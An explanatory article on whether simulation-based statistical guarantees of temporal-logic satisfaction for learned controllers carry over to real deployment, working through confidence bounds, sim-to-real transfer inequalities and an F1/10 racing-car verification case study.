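# Do simulation-based guarantees of temporal-logic satisfaction hold after deployment?

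## What a satisfaction certificate says, and about which distribution

Statistical model checking tests a system whose behaviour is partly random. An engineer writes a requirement in a formal language, runs the system many times in a simulator, counts the runs that meet the requirement, and uses the count to compute a bound on the probability that a further run will meet it. Older verification procedures assumed that every probability in the system was known. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the fact that this is often unrealistic as the reason researchers developed the statistical approach over the past two decades. The approach also suits controllers learned by trial and error. If such a controller is a large neural network, few proof techniques can handle it, but anyone with a simulator can run it thousands of times.

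The bound applies only to the simulator and the starting states that the engineer chose. To find out whether it also holds for the deployed machine, some researchers measure the gap between the simulator and the hardware. Others seek a guarantee that covers a family of distributions, correct the simulated success rate with a few real trials, or test again after every change. A toy example shows how to calculate the bound and where the bound stops applying.

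### A robot with 200 steps

A small wheeled robot has 200 steps to cross a slippery floor and reach a goal while avoiding a forbidden zone. At each step it moves a quarter of a metre in one of four directions. A neural network, called the robot's policy, picks the direction from what the robot observes. The simulator is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Slipping follows the rule of Frozen Lake, a test game used in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023). The intended direction has weight 10, each sideways direction has weight 1, and the robot never slides backwards. On open floor, it therefore moves in the intended direction with probability 10/12 and slips sideways with probability 2/12.

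A fixed policy and the MDP together form a Markov chain, as Chakraborty and colleagues explain, and the probability of any finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Each run produces one such path, called a trajectory. With the policy fixed, the simulator and its starting states determine a distribution over trajectories, called the sampled distribution. The real robot's trajectories come from the deployment distribution. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift, usually called simulator mismatch when it comes from the simulator's dynamics or observations.

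No single state shows whether the robot has met its requirement, since the requirement is about the whole trajectory. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for such temporal properties of real-valued signals. Its grammar, in the version of Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, starts from comparisons between a measured quantity and a constant. The words "and", "or" and "not" join these comparisons, and the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") place them on intervals of time. Write d_zone and d_goal for the robot's distances, in metres, from the zone and from the goal. The requirement is then

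φ = G[0,200] (d_zone ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,200] (d_goal ≤ 0.5).

The robot must come within half a metre of the goal at some step and stay at least half a metre from the zone at all 200 steps, including those after it reaches the goal.

STL also has a numerical reading. The robustness value of a trajectory is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. For a comparison, the value is the distance to the threshold. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "always" the smallest over the interval, "eventually" the largest. For the robot this comes to

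ρ = min{ min over t of (d_zone(t) − 0.5), max over t of (0.5 − d_goal(t)) }.

Suppose in one run the robot passes 0.75 metres from the zone and later stops exactly on the goal. The margins are 0.25 and 0.5, so the robustness value is 0.25, the smaller of the two. In another run it cuts a corner and passes 0.25 metres from the zone. The value is then −0.25, and reaching the goal afterwards does not raise it.

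The satisfaction probability is the probability that a random trajectory satisfies φ. A satisfaction certificate is a lower bound on this probability, with a stated confidence if the bound is computed from samples. The simplest certificates use only the sign of ρ for each run, which shows whether the run satisfies φ.

### From runs to a lower bound

Suppose the engineer runs the simulator 1,000 times, with fresh randomness each time, and no run fails. The observed success rate is 100%, but a policy that fails on average once in 5,000 runs would usually also pass all 1,000.

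The Clopper-Pearson method gets a lower bound out of the record by inversion. Take a candidate value p for the satisfaction probability, compute the chance of a record at least as good as the one observed, and discard p if that chance is below 5%. The smallest p that survives is the bound. With no failures the chance of a clean record is p^1000, so the bound solves p^1000 = 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.997.

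One failure in the 1,000 runs would lower the bound to about 0.995, and five failures to about 0.99. The 95% confidence applies to the procedure, which would give a bound above the simulator's true satisfaction probability in at most one in twenty repetitions, whatever that probability is. Computer scientists call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality is the more familiar tool and a blunter one. To estimate a probability to within ±ε at confidence 1 − δ it requires

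n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, which for ±0.01 at 95% comes to about 18,400. The formula contains no trace of what the runs showed. It has to cover the worst case, a policy that succeeds half the time, and so it wastes the information in a record with few failures or none. Applied to the same 1,000 clean runs, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.961, where Clopper-Pearson gives 0.997. Meggendorfer and colleagues compared several such methods and found the Clopper-Pearson interval the narrower choice when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1, which is where a safety engineer hopes to be. They also warn against the common textbook interval based on the normal distribution (the Wald interval), whose actual coverage can fall short of its stated confidence. On a clean record its width is zero, so ten perfect runs would "prove" perfection.

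### What the bound is relative to

*CORE-RL*, an October 2026 preprint by GS, Ravi and colleagues, turns this calculation into an acceptance test for a buyer, such as a telecoms operator, who receives a policy as a sealed program or a remote service and cannot inspect it. The buyer runs the policy in a simulator and counts a run as failed if it misses the task goal or exceeds a safety budget. Counting both matters because a policy can avoid safety violations by giving up at once. The policy passes if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure probability, at 90% confidence, is at most 0.05. Passing takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 2,275 if a hundred fail. The number grows because a failure rate close to the threshold is hard to distinguish from one just over it.

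The arithmetic depends on the runs being independent draws from one distribution. GS and colleagues ensure this by sampling a new starting state for each episode, resetting the simulator completely, and keeping the noise independent between episodes. If 1,000 runs used 100 random seeds ten times each, they would count as only 100 runs, and the lower bound for the robot would be 0.970. An engineer who tests twenty policies and reports the one with no failures must also correct for that selection by dividing the 5% error allowance by twenty, which lowers the bound from 0.997 to 0.994.

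Each certificate in *CORE-RL* also applies to one fixed setting of the noise on the policy's observations and actions. The following results are for a single policy, trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, on a simulated navigation task. Each row is based on 10,000 episodes with Gaussian noise, scaled to the range of the quantity it disturbs.

| Observation noise | Action noise | Observed failure rate | Upper bound on failure | Verdict |
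|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.033 | pass |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.034 | pass |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.389 | 0.400 | fail |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.674 | 0.685 | fail |

All four bounds are tight, and they can all be correct because each concerns a different distribution. A buyer who has only the first row's certificate and installs the policy behind a slightly noisy sensor has a valid certificate, but not for the conditions in which the policy now runs. The bound also depends on the shape of the noise. Uniform observation noise of intensity 0.05, used in place of Gaussian noise, gave an upper bound of 0.262.

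Noise is one of several things that the certificate takes as fixed. The 0.997 for the toy robot holds for the simulator's dynamics, including the slip probability of 2/12, and for its observation model, in which the robot perhaps sees its exact position. It also holds only for the distribution of starting states used in the simulation. If the engineer always placed the robot by the door, the number does not apply to runs from the far corner. The certificate covers one version of the policy. GS and colleagues trained each of their policies once, from a single random seed, and then froze it; a retrained copy would need its own certificate. The certificate also covers only 200 steps, which a robot on duty all day would exceed within minutes. Fan and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee applies to model parameters drawn from a distribution that the user supplies, and their theorem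 does not establish whether that distribution is the right one.

When a policy passes at certain noise settings, GS and colleagues present those settings as its "operational design domain", a region of safe use. They correct the confidence level for having tested nine settings at once, but the correction covers only those nine. It gives no guarantee for observation noise between 0 and 0.05, where the failure bound rises from 0.033 to 0.400. GS and colleagues also write that the pipeline still needs a test in a real deployment.

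### Carrying the bound to the real robot

How much of the 0.997 carries over to reality depends on how far the simulator's distributions are from the real ones. We can measure this by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that the simulated and real distributions of the starting state are at most η₀ apart, and that, from any state, the simulated and real distributions of the next state are at most η apart. The second assumption covers the whole loop of sensing, choosing and moving, so a sensor error that changes the policy's choice adds to η, as does a slippery tyre.

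The derivation uses coupling, which means drawing one sample from each of two distributions jointly. If the distributions are at distance d, they can be coupled so that the two samples coincide with probability 1 − d. This is done by drawing both samples from the probability the distributions share whenever possible. For example, if the simulated robot goes straight with probability 0.833 and the real one with probability 0.832, a single random number can determine both moves, and the moves will differ in one step out of a thousand on average.

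Now run the simulated and the real robot side by side. Their starting states coincide with probability at least 1 − η₀. As long as they are in the same state, each further step keeps them together with probability at least 1 − η. After T steps the two trajectories are identical with probability at least (1 − η₀)(1 − η)^T. Identical trajectories get the same verdict from φ. The two satisfaction probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the trajectories have separated:

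|p_sim − p_real| ≤ 1 − (1 − η₀)(1 − η)^T.

If the starting distributions agree exactly (η₀ = 0), with η = 0.001 and T = 200, the possible loss is 1 − 0.999^200 = 0.181, and the certificate falls from 0.997 to 0.816. The following values show how fast a guarantee of 0.997 falls as the mismatch or the horizon grows.

| Mismatch per step (η) | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 0.902 |
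| 0.001 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.365 |
| 0.01 | 0.602 | 0.131 | nothing |

At 200 steps, a mismatch of about 0.029 per step is enough to leave no guarantee at all.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the same bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^k for k steps, for two models that need not share a state space. The bound holds if states that are equivalent for the property can be paired so that their transitions match up to ε. They also showed that someone who sees one trajectory, and must guess which of two equally likely models produced it, can be right with probability at most ½ + ½d, where d is the distance between the models. For the robot, d is no greater than 0.181, so that probability is at most 59%. A mismatch that could lower reliability by 18 percentage points is therefore hard to notice by watching a real run or two.

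The bound is too pessimistic for many mismatches. An η of 0.001 could mean that the robot slips with probability 0.1677 on the real floor and 0.1667 in the simulator. This adds an average of 0.2 slips per run to the 33 that the policy already handles, which is unlikely to lower the success rate by the 18 points that the bound allows. Bian and Abate compare their bound with the exact error for a small weather model, using the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. Their theorem bounded the simplified model's error at 0.003, and the actual error was 0.0004.

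The same η of 0.001 could also describe a real robot whose brake fails with probability 0.001 at each step, letting it roll into the forbidden zone. The simulator doesn't include this failure, so every simulated run satisfies φ. A real run satisfies φ only if the brake holds for all 200 steps, which has probability 0.999^200 = 0.819. The loss is 0.181, which is exactly the bound. Bian and Abate prove tightness with a similar construction, in which one model reaches a marked state with probability ε at each step and the other never reaches it. No better bound can be derived from η and T alone, because a slightly slicker floor and a failing brake can have the same η and T. The case is realistic, since a racing car that had passed verification in a model later crashed in a real corridor.

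A tighter bound requires more information about the task or the system, such as when the task ends. If the robot may switch off at the goal, only the steps before that can affect its probability of success. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound of this type for properties without a deadline: the two models' probabilities of reaching a goal differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches the goal or enters a state from which it no longer can. For a robot that needs 80 steps on average, the loss would be at most 0.08 instead of 0.181. The bound requires that the pairing of the two models never match a state from which the goal is unreachable with one from which it is still reachable. Without this condition, the paper shows that three states can differ from one another by at most ε per step,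 for arbitrarily small ε, and still eventually reach the goal with probabilities 0, ½ and 1.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the transfer bound, the "simulation lemma", which limits the error in a policy's expected reward when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002 and notes that the error term grows with the square of the effective horizon. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that such bounds overstate how probability errors compound, and that they become uninformative when rewards far in the future count almost as much as near ones. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) still uses a simpler linear form, which bounds the distance between the real and the modelled state after H steps by H times the error per step, capped at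 1. For the robot, this gives 0.2, close to the exact 0.181. Over 1,000 steps it gives 1, which guarantees nothing, while the product formula still preserves a third of the guarantee.

Total variation measures whether two outcomes coincide, not how close they are, and no sharper formula fixes this. Suppose the real robot moves 0.251 metres per step and the simulated one moves 0.250. The two never land on the same point, so η equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing from the first step. Yet if the policy issues the same commands, the two trajectories end up at most 20 centimetres apart, and a run with a robustness value of 0.25 would have satisfied φ either way. This is normal for continuous systems with little randomness, so a usable transfer bound for them has to count nearby states as matching.

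### Sampling error and mismatch error

Two errors separate the engineer's observed success rate from the real robot's satisfaction probability. Sampling error is the difference between the observed rate and the simulator's true satisfaction probability, and it shrinks with more runs. Mismatch error is the difference between the simulator's satisfaction probability and the real robot's, and it does not depend on the number of runs.

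For the robot, ten times as many clean runs would raise the certificate in the simulator from 0.997 to 0.9997, but would raise the transferred bound only from 0.816 to 0.818. Even infinitely many would raise it only to 0.819. In the *CORE-RL* experiments, sampling error was also much smaller than the effect of observation noise. In the noise-free setting, the upper bound exceeded the observed failure rate by 0.004, which is the allowance for sampling error after 10,000 episodes. Adding observation noise of 0.05 changed the failure rate by 0.36, about ninety times as much. More runs are sometimes the right remedy. On a car-driving task, the same training method produced a policy with an observed failure rate of 0.046 and an upper bound of 0.051, which was narrowly rejected because the threshold was 0.05. Twice as many runs at the same failure rate would have brought the bound under the threshold.

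The confidence level covers only sampling error. "At least 0.816 with 95% confidence" is correct for the real robot if η is at most 0.001, but no number of simulator runs can show that it is. That evidence has to come from physical argument or real data. For example, transitions observed on the real robot can be used to turn the model into an interval MDP, which gives each probability a range instead of a single value.

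Fifteen independent runs of the real robot without a failure, under the conditions of its later use, give a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 0.05^(1/15) = 0.819 at 95% confidence. This is slightly higher than the 0.816 that 1,000 simulated runs support when the mismatch is η = 0.001 per step, and it requires no assumption about the simulator. Simulation gives the higher bound when η is much smaller. At η = 0.0001 per step, the bound transferred from simulation is 0.977, and matching it takes about 130 real runs without a failure.

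## A racing car verified in a model that crashed in a corridor

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale car built for autonomous racing. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used it to test whether a proof about a simulated car holds for the real one. They trained twelve neural networks to steer the car around a corner, tried to prove each one safe in a mathematical model, and then drove the real car 240 times. The verification was exhaustive, covering every trajectory the model allows, so there was no sampling error and any crash by a verified controller had to come from a mismatch between the model and reality.

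### The car and its model

The corridor is 1.5 metres wide and has a right-angled turn. The controller's only sensor is a LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to whatever each of its laser rays hits. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the twelve networks receive the distances from only 21. Ten times a second, a network converts these 21 distances into a steering angle of at most 15 degrees to either side. The throttle is constant.

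For the car's motion, Ivanov and colleagues used a standard "bicycle" model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel and ignores sliding. With their measured constants it reads

ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = (v / 0.45) tan δ,  v̇ = 1.633 (2.4 − v),

where x and y give the position, θ is the heading, δ the steering angle and v the speed. The wheelbase is 0.45 metres and the top speed 2.4 metres per second. At that speed the car travels 24 centimetres between scans, and its tightest turn has a radius of about 1.7 metres. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, this leaves little room to correct a late turn.

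The sensor model calculates each ray's reading from geometry. If the car is at distance d from a wall and a ray leaves at angle α to the perpendicular, the reading is d / cos α. The car's position and heading determine which wall the ray hits, and a ray that hits nothing within 5 metres reads 5. The model has no randomness, so each position and heading gives exactly one scan.

Six of the networks learned to steer using DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and six using TD3, a later variant that trains more stably. Each step without a crash added 10 points to the reward, and a crash subtracted 100. The reward also penalized hard steering, except in turns, to encourage smooth policies, which are easier to verify.

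### What the tool proved

The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the corridor and drives for seven seconds, or 70 steps, which takes it through the turn. The safety property requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls throughout. In signal temporal logic this is G[0,70] (d_wall ≥ 0.3), where d_wall is the distance to the nearest wall.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a verification tool some of them had developed. Verisig starts from a set of positions instead of a single one. At each step it computes a set containing every scan possible from those positions, then a set containing every steering angle the network could output in response, then a set containing every possible next position. These sets may also include values that cannot occur. If none of the position sets touches the forbidden strip along the walls, no trajectory in the model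 does either.

The sets can grow too large to be useful. For a car 0.75 metres from a wall, a ray at 80 degrees to the perpendicular reads 4.32 metres and a ray at 81 degrees reads 4.79, so one degree of uncertainty about the heading becomes almost half a metre in the reading. Verisig also has to follow separate branches whenever a ray might hit either of two walls. Ivanov and colleagues therefore cut the starting range into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each separately. Where that failed, they tried 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. Verifying a slice took between 1 and 6.5 hours on average, depending on the controller, and about 90% of the time went on the car and sensor model, not on the network.

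The tool verified ten of the twelve controllers. For these ten, the satisfaction probability in the model is exactly 1 for any distribution of starting positions within the range. The tool did not finish checking the other two, so they may or may not be safe in the model.

### Hardware runs in two conditions

The real corridor had the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each controller drove ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the corridor left as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

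| Controller | Verified (slice width) | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64×64, no. 1 | yes (0.2 cm) | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG 64×64, no. 2 | yes (0.5 cm) | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG 64×64, no. 3 | did not finish | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 1 | yes (0.2 cm) | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 2 | yes (0.2 cm) | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 3 | did not finish | 9/10 | 0/10 |
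| TD3 64×64, no. 1 | yes (0.5 cm) | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 64×64, no. 2 | yes (0.5 cm) | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 64×64, no. 3 | yes (0.5 cm) | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 1 | yes (0.5 cm) | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 2 | yes (0.5 cm) | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 3 | yes (0.5 cm) | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| All twelve | | 109/120 | 72/120 |

These counts are from the published version of the study. In the preprint, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) listed only seven controllers as verified and reported nine safe uncovered runs, rather than five, for the second TD3 128×128 controller.

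With the surfaces covered, 91% of runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the corridor resembles the model. The results support a weaker claim, that the model describes the covered corridor fairly well. They do not show that verified controllers are safer than unverified ones, because the ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 covered runs and the two unverified controllers in 19 of 20.

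With the surfaces uncovered, the share of safe runs fell to 60%. Most of the drop came from the DDPG controllers, which went from 54 safe runs out of 60 to 22, while the TD3 controllers went from 55 to 50. The first DDPG controller, whose satisfaction probability in the model is 1, crashed in all ten runs. Its real satisfaction probability in that corridor is therefore at most 0.26 with 95% confidence, or at most 0.41 after correcting for picking the worst of ten verified controllers.

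The slice width is a somewhat better predictor of safety than the proof. A controller that needs narrow slices reacts strongly to small changes in its input. The three verified controllers that needed 0.2-centimetre slices were safe in 12 of 30 uncovered runs, compared with 52 of 70 for those that passed at 0.5 centimetres. But the second DDPG 64×64 controller also passed at 0.5 centimetres and was safe in only 2 of 10.

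### Rays that do not return

A laser ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away instead of returning to the scanner, and the car then receives a reading as if there were no obstacle in that direction. If the car is 0.75 metres from a wall, a ray at 30 degrees to the perpendicular should give a reading of 0.87 metres, but a reflected ray gives 5 metres. When the car was standing still, the sensor model predicted more than 90% of the rays that returned to within 5 centimetres. The reflection error of about 4.1 metres is roughly eighty times as large. Covering the surfaces reduced the reflections but did not eliminate them, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in the covered corridor to LiDAR faults as well.

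To test this explanation, they returned to the simulator and made five rays go missing at random around the turn, a pattern they had seen in a scan from a crash. The first DDPG 64×64 controller was then safe in 24% of simulated runs and the second DDPG 128×128 controller in 51%. The first TD3 controllers of each size were safe in 75% and 83%. On the real car, these four controllers had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten, so the DDPG controllers did worse than the TD3 controllers in both settings. This agreement supports the explanation, but because the pattern came from the crashes, it does not test whether anyone could have predicted them.

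Ivanov and colleagues then tried to train a controller that could cope with missing rays, and failed. They had already taken the usual precautions of randomizing the starting conditions and adding measurement noise, but a reflected ray distorts a measurement far more than ordinary noise does. They suggested other network designs, including recurrent networks, which could use earlier scans to predict what the current one should contain.

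### A wrong parameter value and a missing event

A model can be wrong because a number in it is wrong. If the real wheelbase is 0.46 metres and the model uses 0.45, every real trajectory is still close to one in the model. An engineer can measure the error on the hardware, replace the number with an interval, and repeat the proof for the whole interval. Ivanov and colleagues thought it possible to obtain worst-case error bounds of this sort for the car's dynamics.

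The model left out reflections. It gave probability zero to a 5-metre reading from a wall 0.87 metres away, and changing the wheelbase, the top speed or the corridor's width would not have made such a reading possible. The failing brake that made the coupling bound tight for the toy robot was also a missing event. Treating a reflection as a very large measurement error does not help, because the interval would have to let any ray read anything up to 5 metres at every step. Verisig would then have to account for almost every steering angle the network can produce, and would probably prove nothing.

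Real runs reveal an event missing from the model only if it is common enough. If a fault occurs in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 90% chance that ten real runs will miss it. Once engineers know of the event, they can add it to the model, but its frequency and pattern then become parameters whose values may be wrong, like those of any other parameter. The simulated fault had at least two such parameters, the number of missing rays and the stretch of corridor where they went missing, and Ivanov and colleagues set both by hand.

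### Learning the reflections from data

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, estimated the pattern of reflected rays from 115 of the recorded hardware runs. They kept the geometric sensor model and added a second neural network, which predicts whether each ray will be reflected from the car's position, its heading and the geometric model's scan. Rays classified as reflected are given the maximum reading. Because the recordings contained no positions, Waite and colleagues first estimated them from the scans. They then labelled a ray as reflected if its real reading differed from the geometric one by more than a threshold.

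They trained five classifiers of increasing size. The smallest classified every ray correctly in 61% of scans and the largest did so in all of them, but they trained on all 115 runs and had none left for testing. As a further check, they ran the twelve controllers in simulation with the learned reflections. For the ten verified controllers, the original model predicts 100% safe runs, while the uncovered corridor gave 64%, a gap of 36 percentage points. With the medium-sized classifier (five layers of 100 neurons), the average gap between simulated and published real rates for these ten is 18 points, but some errors are still large. The second DDPG 128×128 controller was safe in 88% of simulated runs and in 4 of 10 real ones, a result that would occur less than once in a thousand times if the true rate were 88%. For the second TD3 128×128 controller, the simulated rate of 98% is close to the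 90% that Waite and colleagues took from the preprint, but far from the published 5 in 10.

To make the car safe under these reflections, Waite and colleagues placed another small network, a denoiser, in front of the controller. It converts a scan with gaps into the scan the geometric model would give. With the denoiser, the medium-sized classifier and the second TD3 64×64 controller, they verified that the car takes the turn without crashing from anywhere in the 20-centimetre starting range. The proof needed 8,236 slices, most of them 0.025 millimetres wide, whereas 5-millimetre slices had been enough for the same controller without reflections. Each slice took three hours on average, for a total of about 2.8 years of computing time spread over many processors.

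The model now includes an event it was known to lack, at least for one corridor. The classifier always removes the same rays at a given position and heading, so the proof does not cover a metal door that someone opens afterwards. The proof is also affected by the classifier's errors, which occasionally changed the steering command by the full 30 degrees. Waite and colleagues left testing on the real car to future work.

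### Error bounds, monitors and filters

The survey *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports that simulators for the F1/10 car, now called RoboRacer, still often fail to capture real sensor noise. Some of the same researchers now bound the error of the network that interprets the scan, instead of modelling the scan itself. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced this method and tested it on a toy car on a hill. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extended it to the racing car in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

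The method divides the corridor into regions and records the largest perception error of each run in each region. With N runs and an error allowance α for a region, the region's bound is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of its recorded errors. A new run from the same distribution stays within that bound with probability at least 1 − α, and the allowances of all regions add up to 5%. Verisig then checks every trajectory whose perception errors stay within the bounds. With nine regions, it verified that the car keeps about 21 centimetres from the walls, and 97.5% of 2,000 test runs stayed within the bounds.

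All these runs came from a simulator, so the 95% guarantee applies to the simulator's errors. Runs in the real corridor would include the effects of reflections without anyone having to identify them first, but the method needs many runs. If nine regions share the remaining 5% equally, the formula gives a finite bound only with at least 179 runs, and Ivanov and colleagues had ten per controller in each condition. With enough real runs, if reflections caused large errors in more than about one run in 180 in some region, the bound there would have to grow to cover them, and the proof might fail.

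In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used a runtime monitor instead of a proof before deployment. They tested it in simulation on a DDPG 64×64 controller from the 2020 study, with three or five LiDAR rays removed. The monitor predicts the robustness value over the next five steps and raises an alarm if a collision is possible. It adjusts its error margin as it runs, so it needs no assumption about the distribution, but its guarantee holds on average over a long period, not for any single run. It also requires the exact positions of the car and the walls, which a real car with a faulty LiDAR as its only sensor would not have.

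*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (June 2026) describes a simpler remedy on a real wheeled robot. A filter reduces the LiDAR scan to 11 rays, suppresses isolated false readings, averages the last three to five scans and caps every distance at 3 metres. The verified safety module then needs no new proof as long as the filtered readings stay within the bounds used in verification. This can work when a single ray drops out briefly. But if a shiny panel deflected several neighbouring rays for half a second, the filter would output a row of 3-metre readings, all within the bounds.

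## Carrying a bound from one model to another with approximate simulation relations

The coupling bound for the toy robot counts any difference between the real and simulated trajectories against the guarantee, even if they stay close. An approximate simulation relation allows the two systems to differ by up to a fixed distance, so only larger differences weaken the guarantee. Control theorists developed it to reduce computation. They replace a detailed mathematical model with a simpler one that an algorithm can solve, and use the relation to bound the resulting error. The same argument might extend a certificate from the simulator to the real robot if we treat the simulator as the simple model and the robot as the detailed one.

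### Pairing the states of two systems

The relation is a set of pairs, each made of one state of the simple model and one state of the detailed model. It has two tolerances, a distance ε and a probability δ. In the version of Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, it must meet three conditions:

1. The two starting states form a pair.
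2. The outputs of paired states, meaning the quantities that the temporal property refers to, differ by at most ε.
3. For every pair and every command to the simple model, there is a command to the detailed model after which the next states again form a pair with probability at least 1 − δ.

The third condition depends on how we draw the two next states together. We look for a joint distribution over pairs of next states, one from each model, that preserves each model's own distribution and puts probability at least 1 − δ on pairs in the relation. If one exists, the two models' distributions belong to the "δ-lifted" relation, so called because the joint draw lifts a relation between states to a relation between distributions. When each state is related only to itself, this is the coupling used earlier for the toy robot, with δ in place of η.

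In the earlier example, the robot's real steps are a millimetre longer than its simulated ones. We pair a real and a simulated position at step t if they are at most t millimetres apart. When both robots move in the same direction, the gap grows by at most one millimetre, so their new positions form a pair at step t + 1. If they also slip with the same probabilities, we can use one random number to determine both slips, and δ is zero. After 200 steps the gap is at most 20 centimetres, so ε = 0.2 metres. If the slip probabilities differ by 0.001, δ becomes 0.001.

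### Refining the controller

To use a controller designed for the simple model on the detailed one, the engineer builds a new controller that contains both the original controller and a copy of the simple model. At each step, the original controller reads the copy's state and issues a command. An interface function then converts this command into one for the detailed system, using the current states of both. After the detailed system moves, the new controller observes its new state and draws the copy's next state from the joint distribution, given that observation. For the toy robot, when the real robot slips to the left, the copy slips to the left too.

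Haesaert and Soudjani prove that the detailed system, driven in this way, has exactly the output distribution that the joint draw prescribes, so the guarantee applies to the refined controller. But a neural network trained in simulation and then installed on the robot usually reads the robot's own position directly, without a simulated copy in between. A difference of one millimetre can change the direction the network picks, and the simulated and real robots then move apart. To cover this case, the engineer must treat each robot and its network as one system and include such changes of direction in δ.

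### The transfer inequality

The next step is to tighten the property so that any trajectory within ε of a satisfying one still satisfies the original. For comparisons with a threshold, this means moving each threshold by ε in the stricter direction. The toy robot's requirement with ε = 0.2 becomes

φ₋ε = G[0,200] (d_zone ≥ 0.7) ∧ F[0,200] (d_goal ≤ 0.3).

A simulated run satisfies this formula exactly when its robustness value for φ is at least 0.2.

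Write S for the event that the simple model satisfies the tightened property, and K for the event that the states remain paired from step 0 to step T. If both occur, the detailed system satisfies the original property. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Compositional Abstraction-Based Synthesis of General MDPs via Approximate Probabilistic Relations*, derive the bound from this fact:

P(detailed system satisfies φ) ≥ P(S and K) ≥ P(S) − P(not K) ≥ P(S) − [1 − (1 − δ)^(T+1)].

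The last inequality holds because the starting states form a pair with probability at least 1 − δ, and each of the T steps preserves the pairing with at least that probability. Haesaert and Soudjani start from a pair fixed in advance, so their exponent is just the number of steps. Loosening the property by ε and adding the same correction gives an upper bound.

Suppose that 995 of the engineer's 1,000 simulated runs have a robustness value of at least 0.2. The Clopper-Pearson bound for the tightened formula is then about 0.99. If δ is zero, the same bound holds for the real robot under the refined controller. If δ is 0.001 and there is no uncertainty about the start, the possible loss is again 0.181 and the bound falls to 0.81. Allowing a distance of ε keeps small displacements from lowering the bound, but the possible loss from rare events still grows with the horizon.

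### Two networks, recomputed

Lavaei and colleagues apply the inequality to two networks of four connected subsystems. In the first, each subsystem has three state variables, a sine term and random noise. They replace each subsystem with a single variable on a grid, which reduces the network from twelve dimensions to four. The second network has five variables per subsystem and no sine term. For every subsystem they obtain δ = 0.001, with ε = 1.25 in the first network and ε = 5 in the second. Their rule for combining subsystems adds the distances and multiplies the probabilities that the pairings hold.

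| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Published ε and δ | 6 and 0.003 | 20 and 0.005 |
| Horizon T | 10 | 5 |
| (1 − δ)^(T+1), recomputed | 0.9675 | 0.9704 |
| Published guarantee | at least 96% | at least 97% |
| ε and δ from the combination rule | 5 and 0.004 | 20 and 0.004 |
| Guarantee from the combination rule | 95.7% | 97.6% |

The published percentages follow from the published δ if we round down, which is the safe direction. But the combination rule gives 1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.004 for both networks. The published 0.003 for the first network is therefore slightly too small, and the guarantee falls short of 96% by a fraction of a percentage point. The 0.005 published for the second network is conservative.

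Both percentages are probabilities that the outputs of the two models stay within ε of each other. Lavaei and colleagues state no temporal property for either network, so we cannot tell whether one could still be satisfied after tightening by 6 or 20. A tightening by 20 is also far more than the second network needs. Each output is 0.05 times the sum of five state variables, and the relation keeps the detailed model's state within a distance of 5 from the state that corresponds to the simple model's state. The two models' outputs for one subsystem can therefore differ by at most 0.05 × √5 × 5 ≈ 0.56, and the four outputs together by at most about 1.1.

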